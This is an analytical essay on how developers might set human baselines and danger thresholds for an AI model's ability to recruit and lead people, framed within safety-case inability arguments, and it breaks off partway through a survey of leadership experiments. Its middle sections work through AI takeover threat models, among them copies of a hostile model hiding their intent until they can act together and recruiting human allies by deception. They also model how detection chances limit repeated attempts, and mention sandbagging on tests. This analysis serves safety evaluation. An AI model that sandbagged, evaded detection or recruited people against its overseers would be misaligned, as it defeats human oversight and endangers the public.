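# Human baselines and danger thresholds for AI leadership ability

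## What an inability argument says and where leadership enters it

Leadership ability is the ability to recruit people, give them a workable shared plan, direct them and keep them acting together over time. In an AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, this ability bears on safety. Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. A common reason for judging that it could not is that the model is too weak to design the pathogen, break into the network or copy itself to another computer. Those are all things a model would do alone, but a model that could get forty people to work for it could also use their labor, skills, access and money.

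Human leadership is the natural baseline for judging how well a model would have to lead to be dangerous, because people have led other people for a very long time and researchers have measured some of what they achieve. But a measurement of leadership helps only if it has a definite place in the argument that a model is safe.

### Safety cases and the four kinds of argument

Developers can set out that argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough in a stated setting. Six British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out how the method might apply to advanced AI models. In the paper's account, the developer describes what it wants to deploy and where, names the outcomes it has to rule out, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable limit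 for a stated period. The paper gives 0.1% as an example of such a limit, and thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

*Safety Cases* sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the model is like an infant robber, unable to cause the harm in any setting where it could realistically end up, even an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the model is like a robber in jail. It might cause the harm if it ran free, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model is like a robber who does not steal, because it could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser judges the system safe and the evaluators have grounds for accepting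 that judgment, much as they might if the head of the security service vouched for the diamond.

Developers combine these kinds of argument in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long assessment of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability claim. It also argues that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds it knows about. In its list of limitations, Anthropic concedes that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

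Inability arguments tend to stop holding as AI systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities highly for practicality and the strength of evidence they can provide, but poorly for how well they scale to more capable systems. They do not expect such tests to show that a system is safe if it could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about models that manipulate people, similarly forecasts that future systems will probably pass the threshold that a model's ability must stay below for an inability argument to hold. One model has already passed such a threshold in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that the company's model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them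 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety argument about hacking by Astra therefore has to rest on safeguards.

### The inability claim about people

Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure for showing that a model cannot cause a particular harm. A red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists the strategies by which the model, or someone using it, could bring about the harm. For each strategy it designs a proxy task, a safe stand-in chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the strategy. One of their examples, for a model that might earn money and spread across the internet, is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, using only a browser. Testers then train the model further on human demonstrations of the task. If it still fails, and there is good reason to think the training would have brought out the ability, the developer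 may conclude that the model lacks it. The argument also requires that the model stay unable for as long as it is in use and that the red team be roughly as inventive as the people and models it stands in for.

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The testers may have prompted the model badly, the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or someone may later wrap it in software that makes it more capable. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, reduces these doubts but doesn't remove them, so Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety. Testers can give the model easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it fails those too, it is presumably some way from being able to do the dangerous task itself.

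By their definition an inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, and realistic settings have people in them. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they mention that AI systems might work with bad actors to build weapons of mass destruction. A developer who wants to rule out harm through recruited people needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. The harm in question needs at least a certain number of people acting together for a certain time.
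2. The model cannot assemble that many people and direct them for that long.
3. Tests place the model's leadership ability below a stated level, the danger threshold.
4. The gap between the measured ability and the threshold is wide enough to cover whatever the tests missed.

If all four hold, the model cannot cause the harm by way of people. (It might still cause it some other way, and that needs its own argument.)

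Nobody can directly observe that a model is unable to assemble a group, so that premise has to rest on the test result and the margin. Let *m* be the ability that testers measured, *u* the ability they failed to bring out, and *L* the danger threshold. The developer needs *m* + *u* < *L*, but testing measures only *m*. The developer has to argue for a bound on *u* from how hard the testers tried, how closely the proxy task resembles the real one, and how much the model may gain once it is in use. For leadership, *u* is probably larger than for most technical skills. A single file can show how to fix a bug, but showing how to hold a group together for six months takes six months of messages between one leader and one group, and it is unclear how much a model would learn from them about a different group. A model in use could also build up contacts and trust that it lacked during the test.

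The premise about numbers makes the threshold depend on the harm. A weak leader could lead an effort that takes three people a weekend, but few humans could lead one that takes three hundred people a year. The number of people needed also varies from model to model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can benefit from a dangerous skill it lacks, because a user may supply the skill or the model may outsource the work to other humans, such as crowdworkers, or to other AI systems. Each job the model can do itself means one fewer person to recruit, so a developer cannot determine how many people a harm requires without knowing what else the model can do. The people recruited do not need to share the model's aim or know about it, and those who take small paid jobs online seldom ask what the work is for.

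### What leadership ability consists of

The organizer of a volunteer riverbank clean-up has to recruit volunteers, plan the work, direct it on the day and keep the volunteers coming back, and can be good at one of these tasks but bad at another. Recruiting includes making sure that people who agree by telephone actually turn up. Planning means choosing a stretch of bank that twenty people can clear in a morning, getting the landowner's permission, and arranging gloves and a skip for the rubbish. On the day, the organizer has to send people to the right places and deal with problems, such as the skip arriving at the wrong bridge. The volunteers have to come back because the rubbish will too.

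Winning one person's agreement is a much smaller task. It takes one conversation and ends when the person says yes. Suppose half of those who agree to join the clean-up actually come, so the organizer needs forty yeses to get twenty volunteers. If two-thirds of the group return each month, about six remain after three months. An organizer who was superb in the first conversation and poor at everything afterwards would get one good turnout. Unlike the outcomes of forty separate conversations, the volunteers' decisions also depend on one another. People come partly because they expect others to, so a thin turnout one month can leave almost no one the next.

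So a high score on persuasion is weak evidence of leadership ability, since it is relevant only to the first half of recruiting. A low score is also weak evidence that a model can't lead. Mobilizing people means getting them to act together for a purpose, which is different from changing what they believe and can take hardly any persuasion. A contractor can pay people who don't care about rivers to clear the riverbank. Formal authority, the power to direct people that comes from a job, a contract or an office, works in much the same way. Any measurement of a model's leadership therefore has to state what money and authority the model had.

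### Political strategy as a dangerous capability

An early version of the idea is in the 2023 paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they listed nine capabilities that developers should test for. One is political strategy, which a model has if it can do the social modelling and planning needed to gain and exercise political influence, both on a small scale and in situations with multiple actors and a rich social context. Persuasion and manipulation, which covers shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not, is a separate entry, as is long-horizon planning.

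The separation was a good decision, because influencing many actors who respond to one another takes something that influencing one listener does not. But the definition is about working out what to do. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations, which a model could earn without ever having had a follower. The actor who gains the influence could equally be a human politician advised by the model. Of the four parts of leadership ability, political strategy covers planning well but treats recruiting, directing and retaining only as things to plan for. Shevlane and colleagues also note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, which is a reason to treat carrying out a plan as a separate difficulty.

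### What current safety frameworks cover

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that names the abilities at which a model calls for stronger precautions. None of the three sets a threshold for leading or coordinating people, and only Google's has one for manipulating them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and stealth combined with situational awareness. It also has a level for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory. A model reaches that level if it can systematically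 and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, to the point where severe harm can reasonably be expected. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first, beta framework, but now handles it outside the framework by limiting political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, and Fortune (2025) named biological weapons, hacking and self-improvement among the dangers it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, though OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra on September 1.

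Google's manipulation level comes closest to leadership, but the tests behind it measure only effects on individuals. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers record each participant's attitude and then randomly assign participants to a model instructed to steer them, a model without explicit instructions to steer, or a comparison group without AI. Afterward they measure the attitude again, along with some behavior. Such an experiment could find a strong effect on every participant without showing whether any two of them would act together.

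Developers already test whether a model can help someone obtain a weapon or break into a network. A group recruited by a model would still need one of these, which is a reason to leave leadership out of an inability argument. But the tests measure what the model itself contributes, and the people it recruits may bring what it lacks. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can save a well-funded team from having to recruit a world-leading specialist. The policy has no threshold for whether the model could recruit that specialist.

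The omission matters most where a developer treats a low result as permission to proceed. Google considers a model acceptable for deployment if it reaches none of Google's levels, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability argument, but no measurement supports it for harm done through organized people. Anthropic says that a developer's case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings may at first rely heavily on the limits of what the models can do. Such a case would be an obvious place to report a result on leadership. To use that result, the developer would first have to decide which humans to measure the model against, then set the danger threshold itself.

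## How a comparison with humans becomes a danger threshold

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same task as the model. By itself, it only shows how the model compares with those people. Suppose a model leads about as well as a supermarket manager. To conclude that the model cannot mobilize people for a catastrophe, a developer also needs a reason to think that a supermarket manager's level of skill is not enough to do so.

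The obvious reason to base a danger threshold on human ability is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a known group. Millions of people lead about as well as a supermarket manager, and hardly any of them have caused a catastrophe, which suggests that ordinary leadership ability seldom leads to disaster on its own. This evidence has some force because it covers decades of real people in real settings, which no laboratory test can match. But the same should hold for an equally skilled model only if it resembles those people in several ways that have nothing to do with how well they lead.

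### What the human record leaves out

Few skilled leaders want a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people have the skill and one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe, which makes ten attempts. Ten failures would prove little, because even if each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in twenty. An inability argument is meant to hold even for a model that wants a catastrophe, so only the ten attempts are relevant evidence.

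Human leaders also face punishment if they fail. A manager who tries to recruit staff for a serious crime risks prison, and will probably lose the job even if the attempt fails. Fear of this deters many people from trying and most of the rest from trying again. A single copy of a model has much less to lose. Its developer may retrain or withdraw every copy, but only if someone catches one.

The comparison can also understate the danger because it leaves out the model's other abilities. The supermarket manager cannot design a pathogen, but a model that leads no better than the manager might know as much virology as a specialist. Few people combine the two, so the record contains little evidence about what the combination makes possible. The comparison can also overstate the danger, because the manager has a face, a bank account and twenty years of local acquaintances. A model with equal skill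 and none of these would probably achieve less.

### Repeated attempts

The base-rate argument has its greatest difficulty with the number of tries. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *N* independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million, a person who tries once is harmless for practical purposes, but a model that tries a million times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A thousand attempts are enough to raise the chance to 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

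Developers expect to run models in such numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the outside world may slow them down. For leadership it certainly would, since volunteers answer messages at their own pace. Attempts also use up people. If each one needs forty recruits, a million attempts need forty million. *N* is likely to be far smaller than the number of copies, unless most attempts fail at the first message, before they have used up many recruits.

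### Detection

The 63% figure also assumes that a model can fail any number of times without consequences. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, leads to detection with chance *d*, or fails quietly, after which the model tries again. Detection here means that somebody notices and puts a stop to all further attempts. The model then succeeds on the first attempt with chance *p*, on the second with chance (1 − *p* − *d*)*p*, on the third with chance (1 − *p* − *d*)²*p*, and so on. With no other limit on the number of attempts, the sum is

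*p* / (*p* + *d*).

If *p* is one in a million and *d* is 0.01, the model succeeds before it is detected only about 0.01% of the time. Detection ends the series after about a hundred attempts on average, so being allowed a million hardly matters. The table keeps *p* at one in a million, allows up to a million attempts, and changes only the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Chance that the model ever succeeds |
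|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |

The model's skill is the same in every row, but whether it is safe depends on how likely it is to be detected. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, detection has to be about a thousand times as likely as success on each attempt. A danger threshold based on skill alone therefore leaves out the chance of detection.

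This is awkward for an inability argument, which cannot rely on the developer's own monitoring. But the task itself creates some risk of detection, because any recruit might report the plan. If each recruit independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 3% in a group of three and about 95% in a group of three hundred. An inability argument can fairly count this kind of detection if the recruits know enough to have something to report and a report leads someone to stop the other copies as well, which the police would not do by arresting one group of recruits.

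The formula also assumes that the attempts happen one after another, but a model could start thousands on the same day. Detecting one would then help only if the others were still unfinished. The slowness of leadership helps defenders here, because an effort that takes months gives them months to act.

### Where independence fails

Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so if a way of recruiting people fails because people find it creepy, it will probably fail for every copy that uses it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's approach never works on anyone, and a 10% chance that it works once in 100,000 attempts. The average chance per attempt is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is about 10%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. If the copies all succeed or fail together, it falls to one in a million.

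Other kinds of dependence increase the danger. Copies that share notes can learn from each failure, so *p* rises with each attempt (though the public may learn too, which raises *d*). Copies can also pool their efforts. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to mostly behave themselves until they have a chance to act together, much as a population avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until a revolution has a real prospect of success. A million copies would then make one large attempt with a much higher *p*, and their good behavior before then would be no evidence of safety.

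### Karnofsky against Narayanan and Kapoor

Karnofsky's essay is the best-known argument that human-level skill is enough. It assumes an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on Karnofsky's estimates the hardware used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. Humans could try to switch them off, so they would need servers out of reach, which they could get by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents along the way but doesn't expect the world to stop using AI because of them,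 so people would notice attempts without ending the series of attempts described above.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that humans would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, or would have broad uses for them. If so, nobody would run that many. The reply still finds a takeover plausible, without treating the huge numbers as critical. The original essay describes systems that match people at all remote work, including research and weapons development, so it does not show that ordinary leadership ability in large numbers would be enough for a takeover by a model that is weak at everything else.

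In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect people and organizations to keep most of that control even when AI is much more advanced. Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), distinguishes a system's capability, meaning how well it can solve specified tasks, from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. People can withhold power from a system however capable it becomes, because its power depends on what they allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons where necessary. They conclude that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

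In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They see institutions as an important source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

One objection is that people are already handing over the power. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, points to the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model and to people who let AI answer their email unread. It also observes that a computer can hire people, which is the most important point for leadership. In discussing Amodei's description of powerful AI, Narayanan and Kapoor classify giving directions to humans as a form of power, something people permit. That is right for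 formal authority, which a company can refuse to give to a model, but it fits recruitment less well. An organizer who starts with no money and no office gets power from the people who agree to join, and needs only a way to reach them, so skill at leading is partly skill at acquiring power that no institution granted.

Both positions still hold in part. Karnofsky is right that a low success rate per attempt is not reassuring when a model can make many cheap attempts, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that one can infer little from a score without knowing what money, accounts and authority the model has, and what happens when someone reports it. A developer can account for both points by defining the danger threshold for a particular setting, with a limit on the number of attempts and an estimate of how likely detection is.

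### A percentile, a score or an outcome

The threshold still needs a unit, and a percentile is the most familiar choice: the model counts as dangerous when it leads better than, say, 90% of managers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in practice for persuasion. In the study, AI models and people argued for British policy positions, and the researchers measured how far each shifted their conversation partner's agreement on a 100-point scale. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, randomly chosen online workers shifted it by 4.7 points, top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The models beat these groups by 8.2, 5.6 and 4.6 points respectively. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the figure for AI.

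On a percentile threshold, the model would be at the very top of whichever group the developer had chosen. It would have ranked there even with a much smaller lead, because a percentile doesn't measure how far the model is above everyone else. If the model doesn't beat everyone, its percentile depends heavily on the group. For example, a model could beat 90% of shift supervisors but only 10% of union organizers.

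One proposal compares the model with organized groups of people rather than with individuals. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about when humanity would lose control to AI agents, sets the threshold at agents that are better than the best human groups at strategic action in the real world. Strategic action includes persuasion, delegation and coalition building, skills typical of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It also includes resources, so a clever agent on a laptop with no money would not count. This threshold may be reasonable for marking the loss of human control, but it is far too high for an inability argument about thousands of deaths, because people have killed thousands without outdoing the best-led organizations.

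An absolute score avoids the need to choose a comparison group. The developer sets a fixed mark on a test, such as 65% of the points in a simulated campaign, but then has to justify that number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, notes that a raw score of 60% does not make the real-world risk clear. Where no human baseline is available, it suggests asking experts systematically, for example through a Delphi process, in which a panel gives its judgments over several rounds. In its invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree that scores of 45–65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. Biosecurity experts know which steps of making a weapon are hard, but it is less clear who would know which score in a simulated campaign corresponds to three hundred people working together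 for a year.

The third option is to define the threshold by an outcome, such as the number of people a model gets to act together and for how long. This fits the premise that a given harm needs a certain number of people. It can also give a very different result from a percentile. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of this outside them, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise suggests that turning the ability into real-world influence may be harder. AI can still persuade people to act, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But a donation is one person's act and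 requires no coordination. The absence of visible effects is also weak evidence about a covert effort, which would try to hide them.

A danger threshold is better defined by an outcome than by a score or percentile, because only an outcome shows how much leadership the harm requires. But outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, and nobody should measure the dangerous ones directly, so scores and percentiles will remain useful for estimating where a model stands.

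### People with or without AI tools

Human leaders can also use AI to write appeals, plan rotas and keep track of volunteers. If the baseline includes these tools, it rises as models improve. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that even an arbitrarily powerful AI might never cross such a threshold, since people equipped with AI would keep moving ahead of it. The author accepted that the baseline moves, and mentioned crowdfunding as an earlier invention that let people coordinate in new ways, but thought that AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. *AI is not normal technology* makes a sharper version of this objection against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that if the unit of comparison is a human plus AI, every gain in AI counts as a gain for the human. It gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human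 and a computer together beat the strongest computer alone, although the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

For the base-rate argument, the baseline has to be people without AI tools, because the reassuring record comes from them. Leaders have had powerful AI for only a few years, so they have almost no record that could reassure us about a model shown to be no better than they are. A baseline of people without AI tools also stays the same from one model to the next. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet when developers compare each model with other recent models, because the comparison can hide a worrying absolute level of ability. A baseline of people using the latest model would have the same problem.

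People with AI tools are still relevant to the analysis, mainly for estimating detection. Police and moderators who use AI may catch more attempts, which would raise *d*. A developer may also want to know how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with existing tools, but neither this nor the detection estimate measures whether the model can assemble three hundred people.

### What a baseline study needs

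Human baselines are often too poorly described to support a danger threshold. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

McCaslin and colleagues say a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including anything that might bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. Ideally the testers calculate the sample size in advance, since small samples give noisy baselines. The report should give human results with their margins of uncertainty, and disclose any differences between the human test and the model's. It should also say how much time people had, which tools they could use and what reward they were offered for doing well. Testers can underestimate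 people as well as models by giving them too little time or no reason to try, and underestimating people makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Testers make the opposite mistake if they use a few top performers as the baseline for a harm that an average organizer could cause, and then conclude that a model scoring below them is safe.

Hackenburg and colleagues took unusual trouble to get a strong human baseline. They found their best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants and 9,475 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI. Later, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect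 rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

In the same study, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. In ordinary use it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Equal time and tools are the right conditions for finding out where an advantage comes from. To set a danger threshold, researchers should also test the model with the speed and tools it would have in use, since nobody would slow it down outside the laboratory.

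A study of leadership would need more than this because it measures the performance of a group. Thirty leaders with twenty followers each would require six hundred followers but provide only thirty groups to compare. The testers would have to assign followers to leaders at random, so that no leader gets credit for an easy group, and give human and AI leaders the same money and formal authority. The work would have to last for weeks, because a cheaper study lasting one afternoon could measure recruiting and directing but not whether followers come back.

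## Ordinary managers as the reference group

Ordinary managers are the easiest reference group to use because there are millions of them and researchers have already measured them in laboratories, shops and offices. Economists, for example, have had ordinary people lead small teams for a few minutes at a time, and a developer could put a model through the same tests within weeks. Whether ordinary managers are the right reference group depends on what these studies measure.

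### Separating the leader from the team

A team's result depends on its leader, its members and luck, and their effects are hard to separate in a real workplace. A company may give its best managers the best staff, or assign them to the weakest teams. It also chooses who manages, often by promoting whoever was best at the job below, so the managers a researcher can observe are an unrepresentative sample of the people who could manage.

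The random-assignment method avoids this problem by giving each leader several teams drawn at random. Before the teams meet, the researchers test everyone alone on the kind of problem the team will face. They use those scores to predict how well each team will do, then compare the prediction with the result. Suppose a leader's four teams are predicted to score 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, and they score 12, 13, 12 and 12. The teams beat their predictions by 2, 1, 3 and 1 points, or 1.75 on average. Because the members were different each time, the leader is the most likely cause of whatever the four results have in common.

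As an equation, a team's score *G* is

*G* = *bM* + *cW* + *a* + *e*,

where *M* is the leader's own skill at the task, *W* is the members' skill, *a* is the leader's effect and *e* is everything else, mostly luck. The researchers estimate the weights *b* and *c* from all the teams together. If they leave out the skill terms, *a* becomes the leader's total contribution, which includes things like being quick at sums.

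Four teams are too few to average out the luck, though. Researchers measure these effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for how widely scores spread. If leaders' true effects have an SD of 0.2 and the luck in one team's score has an SD of 1, averaging over four teams only halves the luck. The leaders' averages then have an SD of √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54, which makes leaders appear to differ almost three times as much as they do. Researchers therefore estimate how similar the same leader's results are across teams, and treat the rest of the variation as luck.

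This method works well for a population of leaders but badly for an individual leader. On the same assumptions, measuring one leader's effect to within 0.2 SD either way would take about a hundred teams, more than most people have time to lead. A model could lead all of them in an afternoon if the testers could recruit three hundred followers.

### The hidden-profile task

Social psychologists devised the hidden-profile task in the 1980s to study how groups pool information. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that only they have. The experimenters divide the facts so that each member alone will probably choose wrongly, although the group together has everything it needs to choose well.

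Suppose a leader and three helpers have to choose a venue for a jumble sale, and every advantage counts as one point. All four know that the church hall is cheap, central and has a kitchen, and that the school has parking. One helper also knows that the school has a ramp, another that it has folding tables, and the third that it is free all weekend. Each helper sees three points for the church hall and two for the school, so all three would vote for the church hall, even though the school has four points in total. The leader's view depends on how many of the private facts the helpers share.

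| Private facts the leader has heard | Church hall | School |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

If even one helper stays silent, the result is a tie. Talking longer about the kitchen doesn't help, but groups tend to do something similar. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, cites a pooled analysis of the human experiments in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

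### Leading people and leading AI agents

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) turned the task into a test of leadership. Each team had a leader and three followers and had to answer two questions about a puzzle, such as which species a strange fish belonged to and which virus it had. Each question had five possible answers. Everyone received eight clues, four of them private. Some clues ruled out an answer and the others were irrelevant. Followers could write to the leader but not to one another, so the leader had to ask for the clues, keep track of time and decide. Even a full set of clues sometimes left several answers possible, so leaders gave each answer a percentage chance.

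Each of the 249 leaders led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About half led the people first, and everyone took the second test a day or two after the first. The researchers wrote new puzzles so that the solutions could not have appeared in the model's training data.

Leaders 1 SD above average solved 53% of the problems, while those 1 SD below solved 10%. In one example, the clues left answers A and E equally likely. A typical good leader gave A 50% and E 33%. A typical bad leader gave A 28% and each of the others 18%, not much better than guessing without speaking to the team. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Leadership Skills* (2025), charts the effect of replacing an average leader with one 1 SD better. The score rose by about 0.61 SD for human teams, enough to move a team from the 50th percentile to roughly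 the 73rd, and by 0.67 SD for AI teams. Adjusting for the leader's own puzzle solving, reasoning and typing speed reduced the effects to 0.46 SD for human teams and 0.52 SD for AI teams.

Leaders who did well with people mostly also did well with AI agents. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in both, where 1 would be a perfect match. The corrected figure is better for judging whether the two tests measure the same ability, but the uncorrected one is better for predicting how a particular person would do with human followers. It means that the AI score accounts for about 45% of the variation in the human score. Controlling for the leaders' own task skills lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69, so some of the match came from people who were good at the puzzles in both tests.

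Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams, and wrote "we" and "us" more often than bad ones, but they did not write more overall. They also tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, reading emotions in faces, and allocating resources. Age, gender, ethnicity and education did not predict success. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams but not with AI teams, a difference that is important for testing models.

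The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and nobody had to get several people online at the same time. A developer could have a new model lead thousands of AI teams overnight, but comparing its score with those of the 249 human leaders may be misleading. The correlation of 0.81 comes entirely from human leaders, so it shows that AI followers rank people in much the same order as human followers do, but not whether they would rank AI leaders that way. An AI leader might get every clue from AI followers with a long, exact instruction that a person would skim. Testers would first have to have a range of AI leaders lead both human and AI followers and compare the results.

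### Managers in the laboratory and at work

An earlier experiment, reported in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025), tested something closer to ordinary supervision. In a laboratory at the University of Essex, 186 of the 555 participants each managed four different pairs of workers. Each team solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its overall score was the lowest of its three scores. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the overall score, but not which kind of problem it came from. Workers could see the score only for the kind they were working on, so the manager had to keep asking them. The workers earned a fixed sum, so managers could not motivate them with money.

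A manager 1 SD better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 SD after adjustment for everyone's skills, or by 0.28 SD in total. Workers who were 1 SD more skilled raised it by about the same amount. In an earlier version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), good managers had roughly twice the impact of good workers, so the result evidently depends on how the two are compared. The manager effect is less than half as large as the leader effect in the clue puzzles, probably because every clue there passed through the leader, who also gave the answer. Effect sizes therefore depend on the task as well as the leaders, so a developer cannot apply a threshold from one test to another.

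The best managers kept checking for bottlenecks and kept their workers motivated. Matching people to the right problems also helped, but less. In about half the sessions, the researchers gave the manager's job to the people who wanted it most, and in the rest they chose managers at random. Teams under the eager managers scored about 0.1 SD lower. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that wanting to lead made people better at it.

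Among the 73 managers whose job histories the researchers found on LinkedIn, a laboratory score 1 SD higher was also associated with 0.16 more promotions a year, against an average of 0.25. The same researchers studied a South American grocery chain and estimated that a store manager 1 SD better than average raised sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year per store. This estimate is less secure because the company moved managers between stores for its own reasons, and the researchers reached 25% by scaling up a 13% rise that followed when better managers replaced worse ones.

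Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015), in *The Value of Bosses*, did a similar analysis of 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses over five years at a large company whose workers provide technology-based services. The average worker produced 10.3 units of output an hour. According to the paper's NBER summary, a boss in the top tenth raised each worker's output by about 1.3 units an hour compared with a boss in the bottom tenth. A typical boss had nine workers, so the better boss added nearly 12 units an hour, more than an additional average worker would have. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave. Among these studies, this is the only direct evidence on keeping a group together, and it comes from people who would have given up a wage by leaving.

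### AI models as leaders and team members

Since 2025, several experiments have given an AI model part of a leader's job in a human group. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. The facts given to each member, taken alone, favored the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained participant or GPT-4o. The facilitator ran the discussion but was given none of the facts.

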